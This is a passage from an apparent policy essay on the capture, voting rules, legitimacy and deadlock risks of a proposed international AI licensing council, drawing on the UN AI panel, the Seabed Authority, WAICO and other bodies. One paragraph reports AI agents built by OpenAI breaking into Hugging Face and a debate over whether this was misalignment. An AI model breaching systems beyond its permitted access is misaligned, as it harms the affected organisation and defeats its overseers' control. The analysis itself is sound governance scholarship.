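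A regulator can also come to rely on a company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work because the makers have the engineers to do it. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that this arrangement involved conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the aircraft.

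Even a body that approves nothing can depend on company data. In its first report, the UN panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, without explaining how it had corrected for this. According to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a polemical blog post, the report's claims about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model came from two Anthropic pages and a Mozilla blog post by a participant in an Anthropic project. The claims may be true, and the panel may have had no better sources. A licensing council should not accept a lack of better evidence as an excuse, since it could refuse a licence until its staff had run their own tests.

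Companies also have influence over the governments that vote. The UN panel found that countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services for AI risk "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration*). A government whose hospitals and tax office run on one company's models has a reason to avoid conflict with that company.

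Some of this influence is open. Common Dreams reports that in July the UN and its telecommunication agency, ITU, were due to hold the first meeting of a separate AI commission led by Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce. The other members included Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic. ITU also helped to review candidates for the scientific panel, on which Salesforce's chief scientist has a seat. Salesforce therefore has senior people on both bodies, though this is not evidence of a favour, because the UN had appointed the panel months earlier.

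### How the secretariat can steer members

Staff usually draft the agenda and summarise the evidence, and they know the rules better than most delegates. On a council with 60 members, perhaps 50 would have no expert of their own to check a summary against the original files. If staff present two options, few of those members' delegates will think of a third. Even honest staff may come to favour the applicants they deal with every week, or any policy that gives the organisation more to do.

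Oweke saw some of this while negotiating the rules for the UN's scientific panel. Rival UN bodies lobbied governments for stronger mandates and gave advice based on self-serving readings of procedure. Governments responded by trying to limit the UN's role to administration. The United Nations now says the secretariat doesn't direct the panel's science, though it may provide "substantive support" when the panel asks.

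The secretariat of the International Seabed Authority has faced stronger accusations. Michael Lodge, its secretary-general from 2017 to 2024, appeared in a promotional video for DeepGreen, a mining company now called The Metals Company. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the Authority had given people connected with the company data on valuable areas of seabed reserved for developing countries. In 2023 the German government accused Lodge of taking sides against members that wanted to slow the approval of mining. Critics also complain that the expert commission that examines applications meets mostly in private.

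The Authority denied acting improperly, and Lodge rejected the German accusation. They had some good arguments. Developing countries are allowed to work with commercial partners to explore the reserved areas, and the commission has to protect contractors' confidential data. The Law of the Sea convention gives the Authority the job of both organising mining and protecting the seabed, so staff who try to finish the mining rules are not obviously exceeding their mandate.

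Contractors have not yet got the result they wanted from their closeness to the secretariat. The commercial mining rules remain unfinished, and The Metals Company turned to American law in 2025. In August 2024 the Authority's members replaced Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, by 79 votes to 34. Critics therefore have good evidence that the secretariat was too close to a company, but much weaker evidence that the company controlled the Authority. An AI council might not be able to wait until the next election to correct such a problem, because a single licence could be irreversible.

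### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

Governments widely agreed that the UN's scientific panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke notes that four of its 40 members nevertheless have their main jobs at such companies in the United States (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). At least six others on the UN's list have founded or run technology businesses, including the founder of Alibaba's cloud service. No member lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

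On 21 September 2026, the panel published its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Four days later, Ahmed alleged in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. He reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

The UN's safeguards depend on the members' duty to disclose their interests. When the panel began work, Guterres said such safeguards would help keep its advice impartial, according to the United Nations. But as Tucker and colleagues complained in July, the panel had not published its members' declarations, so the public has to trust that the UN has read and acted on them.

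An acknowledged conflict of interest shows that someone had a reason to favour a company. To show that it changed a finding, critics would need further evidence, such as a draft that became milder after a donor complained, or a pattern of company employees judging risks more leniently than their colleagues. No such evidence has emerged in this dispute, and Tucker and colleagues say the gaps they found are "not evidence of capture." The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the panel doesn't publish the records where outsiders could look for it.

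The panel's conclusions offer some indirect evidence. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (October 2026) that the brief treats the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of AI models to follow human intentions. They would rather ask who built and deployed the agents and why the security was poor. By their account, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and ordinary corporate liability would be a better remedy than more technical research.

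This criticism is partly right, since saying that agents "cheat" can distract from the people who gave them internet access. But the brief also attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment," and it discusses liability. A panel that wanted to protect OpenAI would probably not have chosen this incident for its first brief. The emphasis on controlling models more likely reflects the interests of the panel's best-known scientists. Tucker and colleagues had already noted in July that the panel's priorities resembled those scientists' research agendas, and said they did not doubt anyone's integrity.

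The way the panel agrees on its text may be a bigger weakness. Ressa described its first report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because it contained the minimum that all 40 members could accept. If every member has to accept a passage, a few people with ties to companies could weaken it without winning a vote, and so could anyone else with a strong opinion.

The panel's critics disclose ties of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, has received money from the Omidyar Network. These ties don't make the articles wrong, but ties that are undisclosed, or that a journalist reveals first, can discredit good work. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* of the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, recognises that allegations of a conflict of interest may undermine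 a report however competent its writers are.

### Are equal seats easier to capture?

Equal seats would give votes to many states with no frontier developer and little or no aid budget. Some of them would care much more about getting a new port than about a particular training run, so their votes would probably be cheaper to buy than those of the United States or China. Under weighted voting, there would be little reason to buy a vote that counted for 0.03 percent of the total.

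On the other hand, a buyer needs many equal votes and only a few large ones. Suppose a council has 15 members, and a buyer starts with no support and approaches exactly as many members as it needs. If each of them has a 10 percent chance of revealing the offer, independently of the others, the chance of keeping the scheme secret falls quickly:

| Votes needed for a decision | Members to buy to pass it | Chance of secrecy | Members to buy to block it | Chance of secrecy |
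|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 8 | 43% | 8 | 43% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 10 | 35% | 6 | 53% |
| 15 (unanimity) | 15 | 21% | 1 | 90% |

A higher voting threshold makes a decision harder to buy but easier to block. Which effect matters more depends on the default outcome. Under the two-thirds rule, a developer's home government needs five votes besides its own to protect a project if research may go ahead unless the council forbids it, and nine if every large run requires a licence. Secrecy also matters less than the table suggests, because a government can announce an aid package openly without mentioning the vote.

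Weighted voting also makes capture easier. Under MacAskill's Intelsat-style plan, the United States could make most decisions alone, so a company seeking to influence those decisions would only need to win over the American government. It could do so through ordinary lobbying, in a country where it employs thousands of people. Under equal voting, it would have to win over many governments with different interests.

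A small state can come under pressure even if it has little formal power. By one calculation that Kuziemko and Werker cite, each temporary member of the Security Council has less than 0.2 percent of the voting power, because the permanent members have vetoes. Yet temporary members received extra aid when their votes attracted attention. The donor may have wanted the appearance of broad support as well as the votes.

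If equal representation gives every member state a seat, states have no need to use money to win one. According to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025), states that give more aid are more likely to be elected to the Security Council. If the 60 members of an AI organisation elected a smaller board, generous donors might have the same advantage.

Equal seats seem to lower the risk that one government or company controls everything the council does, but they raise the risk that somebody buys enough votes to stop it from acting. A council with equal votes, a high voting threshold and a permissive default would be especially vulnerable, because buying enough votes to block a decision would cost less than buying enough to pass one.

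### Safeguards and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest protection to adopt. The IPCC (2024) applies its conflict-of-interest policy to its leaders, authors and review editors, and also to the professional staff of their support units, who help prepare the texts. A committee reviews individual declarations, which the IPCC keeps confidential. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to be equally open. Publication lets journalists find conflicts that a committee has missed, though some good candidates would refuse to make their finances public. Disclosure achieves little if people with serious conflicts can still take part in the relevant decisions.

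*Recusal* means that members with a conflict of interest step aside for a decision. The UN panel could easily have excused four members employed by technology companies, since 36 would have remained. Recusal is harder on a council of 15 that needs ten votes to act. If three members step aside, ten of the remaining 12 must agree, so each recusal has the same effect as a vote against. The council could instead require two thirds of those still taking part, or eight votes in this case, but governments would then try to get their opponents disqualified.

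Recusal is hardest to apply to states. The United States has an obvious interest in any vote on OpenAI, but it would also have to enforce the result, and it would be very unlikely to join a council that excluded it from decisions about its own companies. The UN Charter requires Security Council members to abstain from some votes on disputes they are party to, but governments have largely ignored that rule. Recusal would probably work better for the examiners and independent experts than for governments' delegates.

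A stricter option is to exclude people from industry altogether. Under the EU's (2025) rules for the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act, experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission still managed to appoint the panel on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). This suggests that enough qualified people exist outside the companies to advise on the law, but it doesn't show that they could examine an unreleased frontier model without help from someone who had built one.

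A *cooling-off period* stops examiners from joining an applicant for some time after they leave the council. In the staffing plan for 15 seats, 60 technical staff serve five-year terms, so about 12 would leave each year if nobody renewed. Paying each of them for an idle year at the plan's full cost of $400,000 would add $4.8 million, or a fifth of the staff budget. The harm to their careers would be a bigger problem than the expense. At the growth rate that METR reported in November, AI time horizons increase about tenfold in a year, so former examiners would return to a very different field. Many researchers would refuse the job on those terms. A six-month ban, limited to companies whose applications the examiner had handled, would deter fewer recruits, but it would also be weaker because companies could wait that long for someone they really wanted.

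*Pooled funding* puts contributions into one budget, so that donors cannot attach their money to a particular report or inspection. Some donors would give less as a result. A large donor could also still withdraw everything, so the size of each share matters. If 15 members paid $1.6 million each towards the technical staff, the loss of one would cut that budget by less than 7 percent. A poor member might struggle to pay, and a richer state might offer to cover its dues in return for its vote. The whaling commission worried about this, and in 2011 it began requiring dues to come from a government's own bank account. The rule makes such payments harder to hide, but a donor can still send the money to that government first.

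*Open voting* lets parliaments and journalists see whether a country changed its position soon after receiving a loan, and research on the Security Council depends on such public records. But a buyer can use the same records to check that it got the vote it paid for. Under a secret ballot, a government could take the money and vote as it liked. Japan repeatedly proposed secret ballots in the whaling commission, arguing that small countries needed protection from outside pressure. Its opponents rejected the proposals, reasonably, because secrecy would also let a state hide why it changed sides. An AI council should probably publish how each government voted and why, but withhold the names of individual examiners, whom companies might otherwise reward or refuse to hire.

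## How delay and infighting affect legitimacy

A licensing council cannot force anyone to obey it, so it depends on governments and companies believing they should. Giving every country a seat may win the support of governments that other AI bodies have left out. But if members spend their time fighting and decide nothing, the council can lose the support of both those governments and the countries that have the laboratories.

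### Three grounds for accepting a council

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from people having a say in decisions, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from decisions that solve their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from the quality of the decision-making process, such as whether a body is open, accountable and competent. For an AI council, these three kinds of legitimacy depend on representation, results and procedure, respectively.

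Closing the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, its president, Khalilur Rahman, said that trust "cannot be commanded". He said it is earned through genuine representation, transparency, accountability and results, among other things, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

Schmidt argues that representation and results can partly make up for each other. Many people accept a central bank they did not elect as long as prices stay stable. Bad procedure can undermine both, although good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. If a company had secretly written part of an examiner's report, critics would doubt the licence even if the model proved harmless, and they would also doubt governments' votes based on the report.

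When a council with equal seats deadlocks, the countries with laboratories are likely to lose patience first, and they are the members it needs most. Suppose a council of 60 argues for a year over whether to allow a large training run. The deadlock hurts results for every member, but Kenya, like most of them, is still better represented because its vote equals that of the United States. That gives it one good reason to support the council. The United States has little reason to value one vote in 60. It would have joined mainly for results, such as restraint by China, and a deadlocked council does not deliver them.

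### What the surveys found

The evidence mentioned earlier that consensus rules are associated with less problem-solving comes from a survey of people who work in international organisations (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022). The respondents' opinions are useful because they have sat in the meetings. But the survey cannot show that consensus rules caused the difference, because governments may insist on consensus for the problems that are hardest to solve. Respondents who spent a long time negotiating a short passage may also underrate what it achieved.

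Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) ran one with members of the public in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied what people were told about the procedures and performance of organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate. Information about both affected whether people considered an organisation legitimate, and no single quality explained most of the effect. More qualities mattered for economic bodies than for security bodies, and the fewest mattered for climate bodies. A licensing council would deal with both the economy and security, so it is unclear which pattern it would follow.

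Dellmuth and Tallberg later tested how praise and criticism change people's views of five organisations, with almost 10,000 participants in three countries. Criticism had more effect than praise, and messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than those from the organisations themselves. It made little difference whether the message was about procedure or performance. A deadlocked council would therefore struggle to keep public support, because its members would be blaming each other in public and its secretariat's defence would have less effect than their criticism.

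None of these studies covers a body that can stop a company's research. People in the experiments read a short text and answered immediately, whereas a real deadlock lasts for months and reaches the public through news media that may already have taken sides. The council would also need ministers and company executives to obey it before it needed public approval, and people's opinions of an institution are a poor guide to whether they will obey it. A minister who thinks the council has no right to decide may still comply to avoid losing access to chips, while one who respects it may disobey under pressure from a powerful company.

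### The UN vote of November 2026

A recent UN vote shows how these grounds can diverge. The General Assembly's Second Committee deals with economic questions, and every UN member state can vote in it. In late November 2026 it approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives the same votes for and against but only 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia, and the full General Assembly is due to consider it in December.

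The draft has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military AI. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development, and covers support for the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. None of these provisions would license or stop a research project. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the vote as a choice by countries that want to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them.

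The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain pointed out that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus, though Britain's opposition alone would have prevented consensus on any text.

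Governments approved the rules for the panel and the dialogue without a vote in August 2025, and only two voted against the panel's members in February 2026. Nine months later, 57 voted against a text meant to support both bodies. These votes were on different questions, so they do not measure a fall in trust. Germany and Spain help pay for the panel, but the EU still objected to the draft. A procedural dispute can evidently make a proposal lose votes from countries that favor the institutions it supports.

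General hostility between Washington and the rest of the UN does not explain the result either, because more than 50 other countries sided with the United States on AI. At the same meeting, the United States opposed a text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings held in Tehran, and the committee approved that text by 179 votes to 3. A text on trade passed by 134 to 3.

Some countries that did not vote against the draft also had reservations. Mexico supported it but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. Zambia's complaint matters for any council with equal seats, because a country that cannot afford to send experts to the meetings has little influence over what the council votes on.

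The result also shows the dilemma for a council choosing a voting threshold. The draft won 58 percent of the 136 votes cast for or against it, but the support of only 41 percent of UN members. A two-thirds requirement would have meant 91 votes, 12 more than the draft received. If the text had been a binding rule on training runs, that requirement would have left the council with no rule, while a simple majority would have produced one that the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan rejected, and many of them would have questioned whether they had to follow it.

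### The countries outside and China's new organisation

Supporters of UN rules have a strong argument about representation. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, cites a finding by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Most of the 118 are developing countries. Only G7 members had joined all seven initiatives, which included the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the Bletchley Park summit.

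This count shows which governments were absent, and some of them may never have asked to take part. But they are interested now. Xinhua reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's debate in September, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

China has built an organisation around this grievance. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and governments signed the founding agreement a year later. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO nevertheless operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

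WAICO is not yet fully operational. A committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the decision published by Beijing Daily (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the now 38 founding members to ratify, and that preparations for full operation were still under way a few days later. The agreement needs two more ratifications to enter into force.

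Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans for WAICO with 14 other AI governance bodies and documents. They gave each a score from 0 to 1, in steps of one half, for how much it emphasises each of several principles. They then calculated its orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

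A positive score means that sovereignty, development and openness outweigh rights and safety. They also rated membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. These are some of the results:

| Body or document | Openness of membership | Orientation |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as planned) | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 0.0 |
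| Bletchley summit | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 0.30 | −1.5 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 |

Guey and colleagues emphasise that WAICO has no established rival in its corner of this map. The opposite corner matters more for a licensing council. A council open to every state and devoted mainly to safety would have a membership score of 1 and probably an orientation below zero, and none of the 15 cases has both. Governments may not have got round to creating such a body, or most countries may want access to AI more than they want someone to restrain it. In that case, equal seats alone would not make them value the council, and it would also have to offer them some of the benefits.

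The scores are judgements about public documents, and nobody has yet tested whether other researchers would give the same scores. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though they are frank about WAICO's weaknesses. In June they gave it one point out of five for how much of its structure and rules was in place. It would score at least three now because it has a charter, voting rules and a list of members.

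Before the signing, they also predicted that most members would be developing countries that the Western-led bodies had left out, and that few would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mainly by rich democracies. Both predictions seem right. Of the 37 members listed by SESEC, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belonged to the Global Partnership.

Dissatisfied governments sometimes set up a new institution to contest the rules of an old one. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this *competitive regime creation*. WAICO partly fits this description, although its founders say they want to support the UN. Guey and colleagues think it is more likely to become a place where developing countries agree on common positions before they go to larger forums. WAICO had not united its members into a bloc by November. Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua sponsored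 the draft in the Second Committee, but Zambia, another founding member, abstained.

### How lost trust becomes lost power

A government that has lost confidence in an organisation can stop paying, ignore decisions, leave, or support a competitor. Each step tends to make the next one easier, as the American relationship with UNESCO shows. The United States stopped paying its dues in 2011 and lost its vote in 2013 because of the arrears. In 2017 it announced that it would leave, citing its arrears, anti-Israel bias and the need for reform at UNESCO. UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 without the United States. The Biden administration rejoined in 2023, partly because it worried that China was gaining influence over technology standards, and the Trump administration is due to withdraw again at the end of December 2026.

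Money would probably be an AI council's smallest problem, because the other members could cover a member's unpaid share. They could not make up for the lost access if a government stopped letting examiners into its data centres.

Disobedience spreads because governments comply partly in exchange for others doing the same. Suppose the council forbids a company's training run and the company's government allows it anyway. Companies elsewhere will ask their own governments why they should keep waiting. Punishing the first government would show that the rule still applies. If the other members are too divided to agree on a penalty, each must decide whether to keep accepting the disadvantage of a restriction that its competitors ignore. Infighting that prevents a penalty does more harm than a slow decision, since a late penalty might still deter the next company.

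Complete withdrawal has been rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019) found about 200 cases in 493 organisations since 1945. Their evidence pointed to geopolitics rather than nationalism at home, which many commentators blame. States were more likely to leave when their preferences differed from those of other members, when others had left, and when a leading state had gone. All three conditions could arise quickly on an AI council if the United States or China left. The past may be a poor guide to the present, because in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies at once, though some of those were UN offices that have no members to withdraw.

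In January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization. He objected to its results (the handling of COVID-19), its procedures (a failure to reform and political influence) and what he called unfair American payments. Argentina announced two weeks later that it would leave too, and the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. But the remaining members agreed to pay higher dues, and in May 2025 they adopted an agreement on pandemics that had taken more than three years to negotiate. They could do this because most of the work against pandemics takes place outside the United States. An AI council would probably find it harder to continue without the United States, because most frontier AI research takes place there.

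Rival bodies weaken an organisation by giving its critics an alternative. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and that year joined Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands in setting up a body to manage whales and seals in the North Atlantic. Norway used its right to object to the commission's ban on commercial whaling and resumed it in 1993. After Japan left in 2019, the commission still had its ban but had lost direct authority over most of the commercial hunting that the ban was meant to stop. The ban still had some force, since Japan ended its Antarctic hunts when it left and restricted commercial whaling to its own waters.

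If two AI bodies issued licences, a company could apply to the more lenient one, and each body would have a reason to relax its standards to keep members. This danger is hypothetical for now because WAICO does not license research. Rivalry also has some advantages. Guey and colleagues cite Cihon, Maas and Kemp, who argued that competing forums can experiment and adapt in ways that a single body cannot. This is a good argument for having several groups that develop safety tests, but a much weaker one for having several that can authorise the same dangerous training run.

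An organisation can also become ineffective without losing any members. Julia Gray (2018) examined international economic organisations and judged about 10 percent of them to be dead and another 38 percent to be "zombies", which still held meetings and employed staff but made little progress on their mandates. Becoming a zombie might be the most likely outcome for a deadlocked AI council. This could be more dangerous than an open collapse, because governments that cited the council as proof that laboratories were being monitored would feel less pressure to do it themselves.

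### When slow agreement helps

Delay does not always make a body less legitimate, and some delay may be needed to win acceptance. At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, wrote an accord in private. Several countries that had not taken part objected, and the conference only "took note" of the text. The next attempt took six years of open and often bitter argument and produced the Paris Agreement, which entered into force less than a year after its adoption and which nearly every country joined.

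Research on individuals partly supports the idea that people accept decisions they dislike if they think the process was fair. Tom Tyler, who interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), found that fair treatment shaped their view of the authorities more than whether they got what they wanted. In a large number of experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) confirmed that fair procedures help, but found that whether people liked the decision mattered far more for whether they accepted it. A government that stands to lose an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably also care more about the decision than the procedure.

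Another advantage of open disagreement is that governments learn what the others want. Guey and colleagues cite a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that seemed to agree on a few principles but differed widely over what those principles meant. If the Second Committee had approved a vaguer text by consensus, governments might have discovered such differences only when somebody tried to apply it. After the recorded vote, they know that Mexico wants existing mandates respected and that Zambia wants money for travel and experts, and negotiators could meet both demands.

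These benefits depend on what members do with the time. Six years of argument about emissions gave governments a chance to change the text and persuade their own parliaments. A six-month vacancy caused by a quarrel over an aircraft carrier would not help anyone get their views on AI heard. The speed of AI progress also limits how long a council can ask people to wait. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task that AI models can complete would double 20 times in six years.

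The Paris Agreement also requires little of governments. Each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it, which may be why so many consented. Even so, the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. A licensing council would require much more of governments, so it would probably need longer to win the same consent, and it would have less time in this field.

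## Rules that could keep a council working

A treaty can deal in advance with most of the ways a council stops working. Nearly all of the rules below already exist somewhere, though some have never helped because they take effect only if a government invokes them, and none has. Each rule also shifts power, so whoever loses it has a reason to object.

### Keeping seats occupied

The simplest rule is to keep members in office after their terms end until a successor takes over. Judges of the International Court of Justice do this under the United Nations' *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, and even after being replaced, they finish the cases they have begun. Germany's constitutional judges also stay on, according to the German broadcaster DW. If the WTO's Appellate Body had worked this way, the United States could not have emptied it by blocking every new appointment.

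Under a rule that lets members stay on until their successors are confirmed, a senator who preferred the outgoing member to the president's nominee could keep that member in office by delaying the confirmation. The rule also doesn't help a new council, which has no members to stay on. Congress would probably accept the rule with a time limit, since members of several American regulatory commissions already stay on after their terms end.

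Named alternates cover deaths and resignations as well. At the International Monetary Fund, when an executive director leaves early, the alternate takes over until member countries elect a replacement. But the US Senate also has to confirm the American alternate, so an alternate helps only if the Senate has already approved one. A government that feared a hostile hearing for its preferred candidate could also use this rule to leave the main seat empty and act through the alternate for years.

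A government could fill an empty seat for a limited period with a temporary delegate who doesn't need the legislature's approval, much as a chargé d'affaires runs an embassy that has no ambassador. The US Constitution seems to allow this. In 1892 the American consul general in Bangkok fell ill and left his duties to a missionary, Lewis Eaton. The Supreme Court ruled in 1898 that Eaton had not needed Senate confirmation, because he had done the job for a limited time and under special conditions. American law now generally lets acting officials serve for 210 days, or longer while a nomination is pending. In the simple model of confirmation times used earlier, about a third of nominees would still be waiting after 210 days. Temporary delegates would give presidents more power at the Senate's expense, so senators might agree to them only if the delegates could not vote on the largest training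 runs.

Staggered terms keep most seats from falling vacant at once. Five of the International Court of Justice's 15 seats come up for election every three years. The UN Secretary-General started the cycle by drawing lots to decide which of the first judges would serve shorter terms. Staggering slows a government that blocks appointments but doesn't stop it. The Appellate Body's terms were staggered too, yet in less than three years the American refusals left it unable to hear new appeals. Staggering also protects the sitting members' supporters, because a new majority of governments has to wait to change the court. It would do little for a council of diplomats, whom governments can recall at any time.

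### When another authority fills the seat

A deadline puts pressure on whoever is late. Each chamber of Germany's parliament elects half of the 16 constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority, so a party with a little over a third of the votes could keep seats empty. Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* explains that, since December 2024, the other chamber may elect a successor if the first has not done so within three months of receiving the court's own nomination. The law then treats the judge as the first chamber's choice, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *It must not be possible for the rule of law* (2024).

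The deadline needed a constitutional amendment, which 600 of the 733 members of the lower house supported. The deadline also weakens the principle that both chambers choose equally, because if one chamber cannot agree in time, the other may choose in its place.

In July 2025 Germany's lower house cancelled a vote on three Constitutional Court judges after more than 20 Christian Democrats refused to support one of them, Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, mainly because of her views on abortion. She withdrew in August and the house filled the seats in September, according to DW's *Germany fills Constitutional Court positions* (2025). OSW, a Warsaw research centre, had noted that the choice would pass to the upper house if the deadlock lasted until October. The deadline may have hurried the parties, but the governing coalition was embarrassed enough to want a quick settlement anyway.

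The International Court of Justice has an older fallback for deadlocked elections, though it has never filled a seat there. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council must both elect each judge. If they still disagree after three meetings, either can call a conference of six people, three from each body, to propose a name. If the conference fails too, the judges already elected choose from the candidates who received votes, and the eldest judge breaks any tie.

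In the 2017 election to the International Court of Justice, the General Assembly preferred the Indian judge Dalveer Bhandari, while the Security Council preferred the British judge Christopher Greenwood. Britain considered asking for a joint conference of the two bodies, the fallback for a deadlocked election. Sievers and Daws (2018), in *2017 ICJ election upends the status quo*, explain that this would have caused resentment because the Security Council would have halted the voting in the Assembly, where Bhandari had 121 of 192 votes. The conference might also have dropped both men. The only one ever held, in 1921, passed over a Chilean and a Belgian and chose a Norwegian whom nobody had nominated. Britain withdrew Greenwood instead. When one side has to request a fallback, other governments can easily see it as that side's trick, so the fallback should take effect automatically at a deadline.

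The other members of an AI council could fill an overdue seat from a list of names that the country submitted when it joined. But the US Constitution would almost certainly not let foreign governments appoint someone to act for the United States. The members could elect an American expert who voted in a personal capacity, as the American judge in The Hague does, but the US government would feel little duty to enforce a decision that depended on that vote. Alternatively, a national law could let the president appoint someone if the Senate had not voted within, say, 120 days. American courts might reject that too, because the Constitution requires the Senate's consent and a failure to vote may not count as consent. Legislatures would be more likely to refuse this rule than any other rule for appointments.

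### Counting the votes differently

If nobody else may fill an empty seat, the council can leave it out when calculating the majority needed for a decision. The assembly of the International Seabed Authority, in which every member state has a seat, already has a similar rule. Under *Section 4. The Authority* of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and these must include a majority of the members taking part in the session. A fifth of the members can also postpone a vote once, for at most five days, which gives a late delegation a chance to arrive.

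With 11 of 15 seats filled, two thirds is eight votes, which is still a majority of all 15. With only six filled, four governments could decide for everyone, so the treaty would need to set a minimum, perhaps eight votes. A quorum counted from filled seats can shrink in the same way, so it needs a minimum too. These rules favor governments that appoint quickly. China could probably send a new member within days, while the United States might need six months and would have no vote in the meantime.

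A voting threshold that falls with time, as Intelsat's did after 60 days, gives power to the larger side. Suppose a council needs ten votes out of 15 in the first month and eight afterwards. Eight members who agree have little reason to compromise, because they can wait for the lower threshold. The rule suits decisions that can safely wait a month. Italy elects its president under a similar rule, with a two-thirds majority required in the first three ballots and an absolute majority after that. In 2022 most electors cast blank ballots in the first round.

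Governments may also refuse to vote even when the rules allow it. The WTO's founding agreement lets members vote if they cannot reach consensus. Van den Bossche writes in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* that members expected each other to block decisions only over a vital national interest, but some have recently blocked the addition of agreements on investment and electronic commerce. Unresolved deadlock also shifts power. *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) warned that when members could not agree on new rules, the judges who interpreted the old ones became more powerful than anyone had intended. The United States later made much the same complaint when it blocked the appointment of judges.

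A *double majority* requires most of the states and also most of something else, such as population or contributions. In the EU's Council of Ministers, a decision usually needs the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, and at least four states must oppose it to block it. On an AI council, the choice of second measure would determine which states gained, as it does with weighted voting. Counting contributions would favor the largest donors, and counting computing power would let the United States block everything alone. The EU's four-state rule would prevent that, but it would also make the arrangement much less attractive to the United States. A double majority may persuade large states to join, but it does not prevent deadlock, because it adds another way for a proposal to fail.

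A council can settle ties by giving its chair a casting vote, as the International Court of Justice does with its president. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven on a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over its rule in what is now Namibia. The court's president, Percy Spender of Australia, cast the deciding vote to dismiss it. Three other judges had not taken part, which helped produce the tie, and many African governments distrusted the court for years afterwards. Rotating the chair would spread this power among members, but a casting vote would not help a council that needs a two-thirds majority.

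### When silence counts as approval

Under *reverse consensus*, a proposal passes unless every member rejects it. The WTO has adopted dispute rulings this way since 1995. Before then, the losing government could block a ruling by objecting. Now the winning government would have to object too, so in practice a ruling that nobody appeals always passes. The rule moves power from the members to the experts who write the ruling.

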